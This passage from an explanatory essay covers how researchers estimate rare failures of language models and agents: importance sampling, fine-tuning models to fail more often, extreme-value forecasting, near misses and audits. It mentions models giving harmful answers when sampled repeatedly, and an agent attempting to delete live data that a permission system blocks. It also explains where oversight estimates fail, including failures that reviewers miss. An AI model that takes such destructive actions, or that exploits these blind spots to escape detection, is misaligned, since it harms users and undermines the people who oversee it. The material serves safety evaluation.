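If an estimate is off by a factor of five, a true rate of one in a million might come out as one in 200,000 or one in five million. That could still be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-10,000 failure.

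The methods would do worse in practice. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities when assessing a real system. They also point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so its estimate before adjustment is zero.

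Their own method divides the path to a rare event into stages. If one case in ten passes each of six stages, one in a million passes all six. At each stage, the method keeps the cases that came closest to the event, varies them and moves on to the next stage. It was usually more accurate than recombining internal activity when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. But the recombining method tends to overestimate, so it can score better if underestimates count for much more, as they should when the failure is as serious as a deleted database.

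Later researchers have sampled random outputs instead of random inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

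They then made unsafe versions of the models by shifting their internal activity, and weighted the results. This method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones.

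An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and its false alarms can outnumber real failures when those are rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will be around one in 10,000 even if the true rate is one in a million.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Its method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth for events rarer than one in ten million. In Yang and Mittal's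 tests, the search method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

The most dangerous error occurs when the altered model fails in only some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original fails by one route once in a million runs and by another nine times in a million. The altered model fails by the first route in half its runs, but by the second only once in ten million. Nearly every batch of 1,000 runs will give an estimate of about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. About one batch in 10,000 will include the second route and give an estimate of 9%. The average over all batches is correct, but a researcher who runs one batch will almost certainly get an estimate that looks consistent but is far too low.

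Long tasks make this worse because a run's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to choose each token in a run, the run's weight after 1,000 tokens is about 1/21,000. An agent's run can be much longer than that. None of these experiments measured how often an agent damages a real system.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

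Even a perfect estimate for each test request would not cover the worse requests that users will eventually make. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst request will be among many more than they tested. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They convert each probability into a score,

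ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend it. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the upper tails of many different distributions have similar shapes.

In an invented example of such a line, the exponent of the worst probability halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and then to 10⁻¹.

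| Requests | Probability of the behaviour for the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test requests had an average error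 of a factor of about 250.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked each answer for a keyword from the instructions. Forecasts for the worst request were off by 17 percentage points on average. In another test, which used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was 5 points.

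The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Forecasting the risk across a billion requests from a test of 1,000 would mean extending the line a millionfold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. If users start giving an agent a new kind of work, the line may not predict the risks of that work.

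Angell and colleagues have since combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the risk of each test request and extreme value theory to forecast the risk of unseen ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably (2026)* trains the model itself so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. The training splits tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for real use. It then reduces the forecast's errors on the large set, but only through changes that also lower the risk scores, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

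### When near misses help and when they mislead

A request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer is a kind of near miss, even if the actual answer was harmless. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the highest such probability during real use to see how close a model is to misbehaving. Developers can also use ordinary near misses, such as an attempt to delete live data that a permission system blocks, to help estimate how often damage will occur. They can multiply the rate of dangerous attempts by the share that get through.

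Suppose an agent makes 200 dangerous attempts in a million actions, and tests show that the permission system lets through 1% of such attempts, so the expected number of damaging actions is two. A direct count of damaging actions could easily be zero or four by chance, whereas a count of 200 attempts is usually within about 15% of its long-run average. The estimate still depends on how accurately the tests measured the 1%.

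Near misses are misleading if their causes differ from those of serious failures. In most of the incidents that Uber recorded before the fatal crash in Tempe, another vehicle had hit the test car, so Uber would have learned little from them about pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The share of attempts that get through can also change. Suppose the developer of the agent with 200 dangerous attempts trains it to avoid the kinds that the permission system blocks. Attempts might fall to 20 while the same two still get through, which raises the share from 1% to 10%. An estimate based on the old 1% would be 0.2 damaging actions, a tenth of the real number. Training an agent only on failures that someone caught can have this effect, because the uncaught ones remain.

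People also overlook near misses, perhaps more often than they overlook damage, because nothing has gone wrong to prompt them to look. If reviewers relax, they will record fewer near misses as well as fewer failures. Automatic logs avoid this problem when a safeguard blocks an action, but not when a dangerous action happens to do no harm.

### Finding failures nobody has thought of

The methods measure different things and require people to know different amounts about a failure in advance.

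| Method | What it estimates | What people need to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | Miss rate m, and failure rate p when combined with recorded failures | What realistic failures look like |
| Two reviewers | Both p and m | Nothing specific, but one of them must recognise the failure |
| Random audit | Uncaught failures, p × m | Nothing specific, but the auditor must recognise the failure |
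| Importance sampling | p for a chosen failure, under test conditions | How to define the failure |
| Tail forecasting | p for the riskiest requests | How to define the failure, and what requests to expect |
| Near misses | p for failures of a similar kind | Which events come before damage |

In the earlier example with two reviewers, 30 failures in 100,000 actions would make p about 0.03%. The first reviewer missed a third of the failures, the second missed half, and together they missed a sixth.

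Importance sampling and tail forecasting don't involve the people who check the agent's work, so they can't measure m. But an altered model could help by easing the shortage of natural-looking seeded failures that Yin and colleagues described, provided it fails in the same ways as the original. Reviewers would then face kinds of failure too rare for anyone to have seen in ordinary use.

Importance sampling can also find an unexpected route to a failure that someone has already defined. The definition can be broad. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as buggy if another AI model flags a bug in it. But that model has to detect the bug, and its false alarms have to be rarer than the failures.

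Audits and independent reviews are better suited to failures nobody has imagined, because a person who looks closely at real work can notice a problem without having defined it first. The biologists who reviewed their agent's steps found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. An audit of 1,000 actions would probably reveal an unforeseen failure that occurs once in 100 actions, but would have only about a 1% chance of including one that occurs once in 100,000. None of these methods gives a trustworthy rate for a failure that is both unforeseen and that rare. A company can still limit the damage from such a failure by restricting the agent's access and keeping backups it cannot reach.
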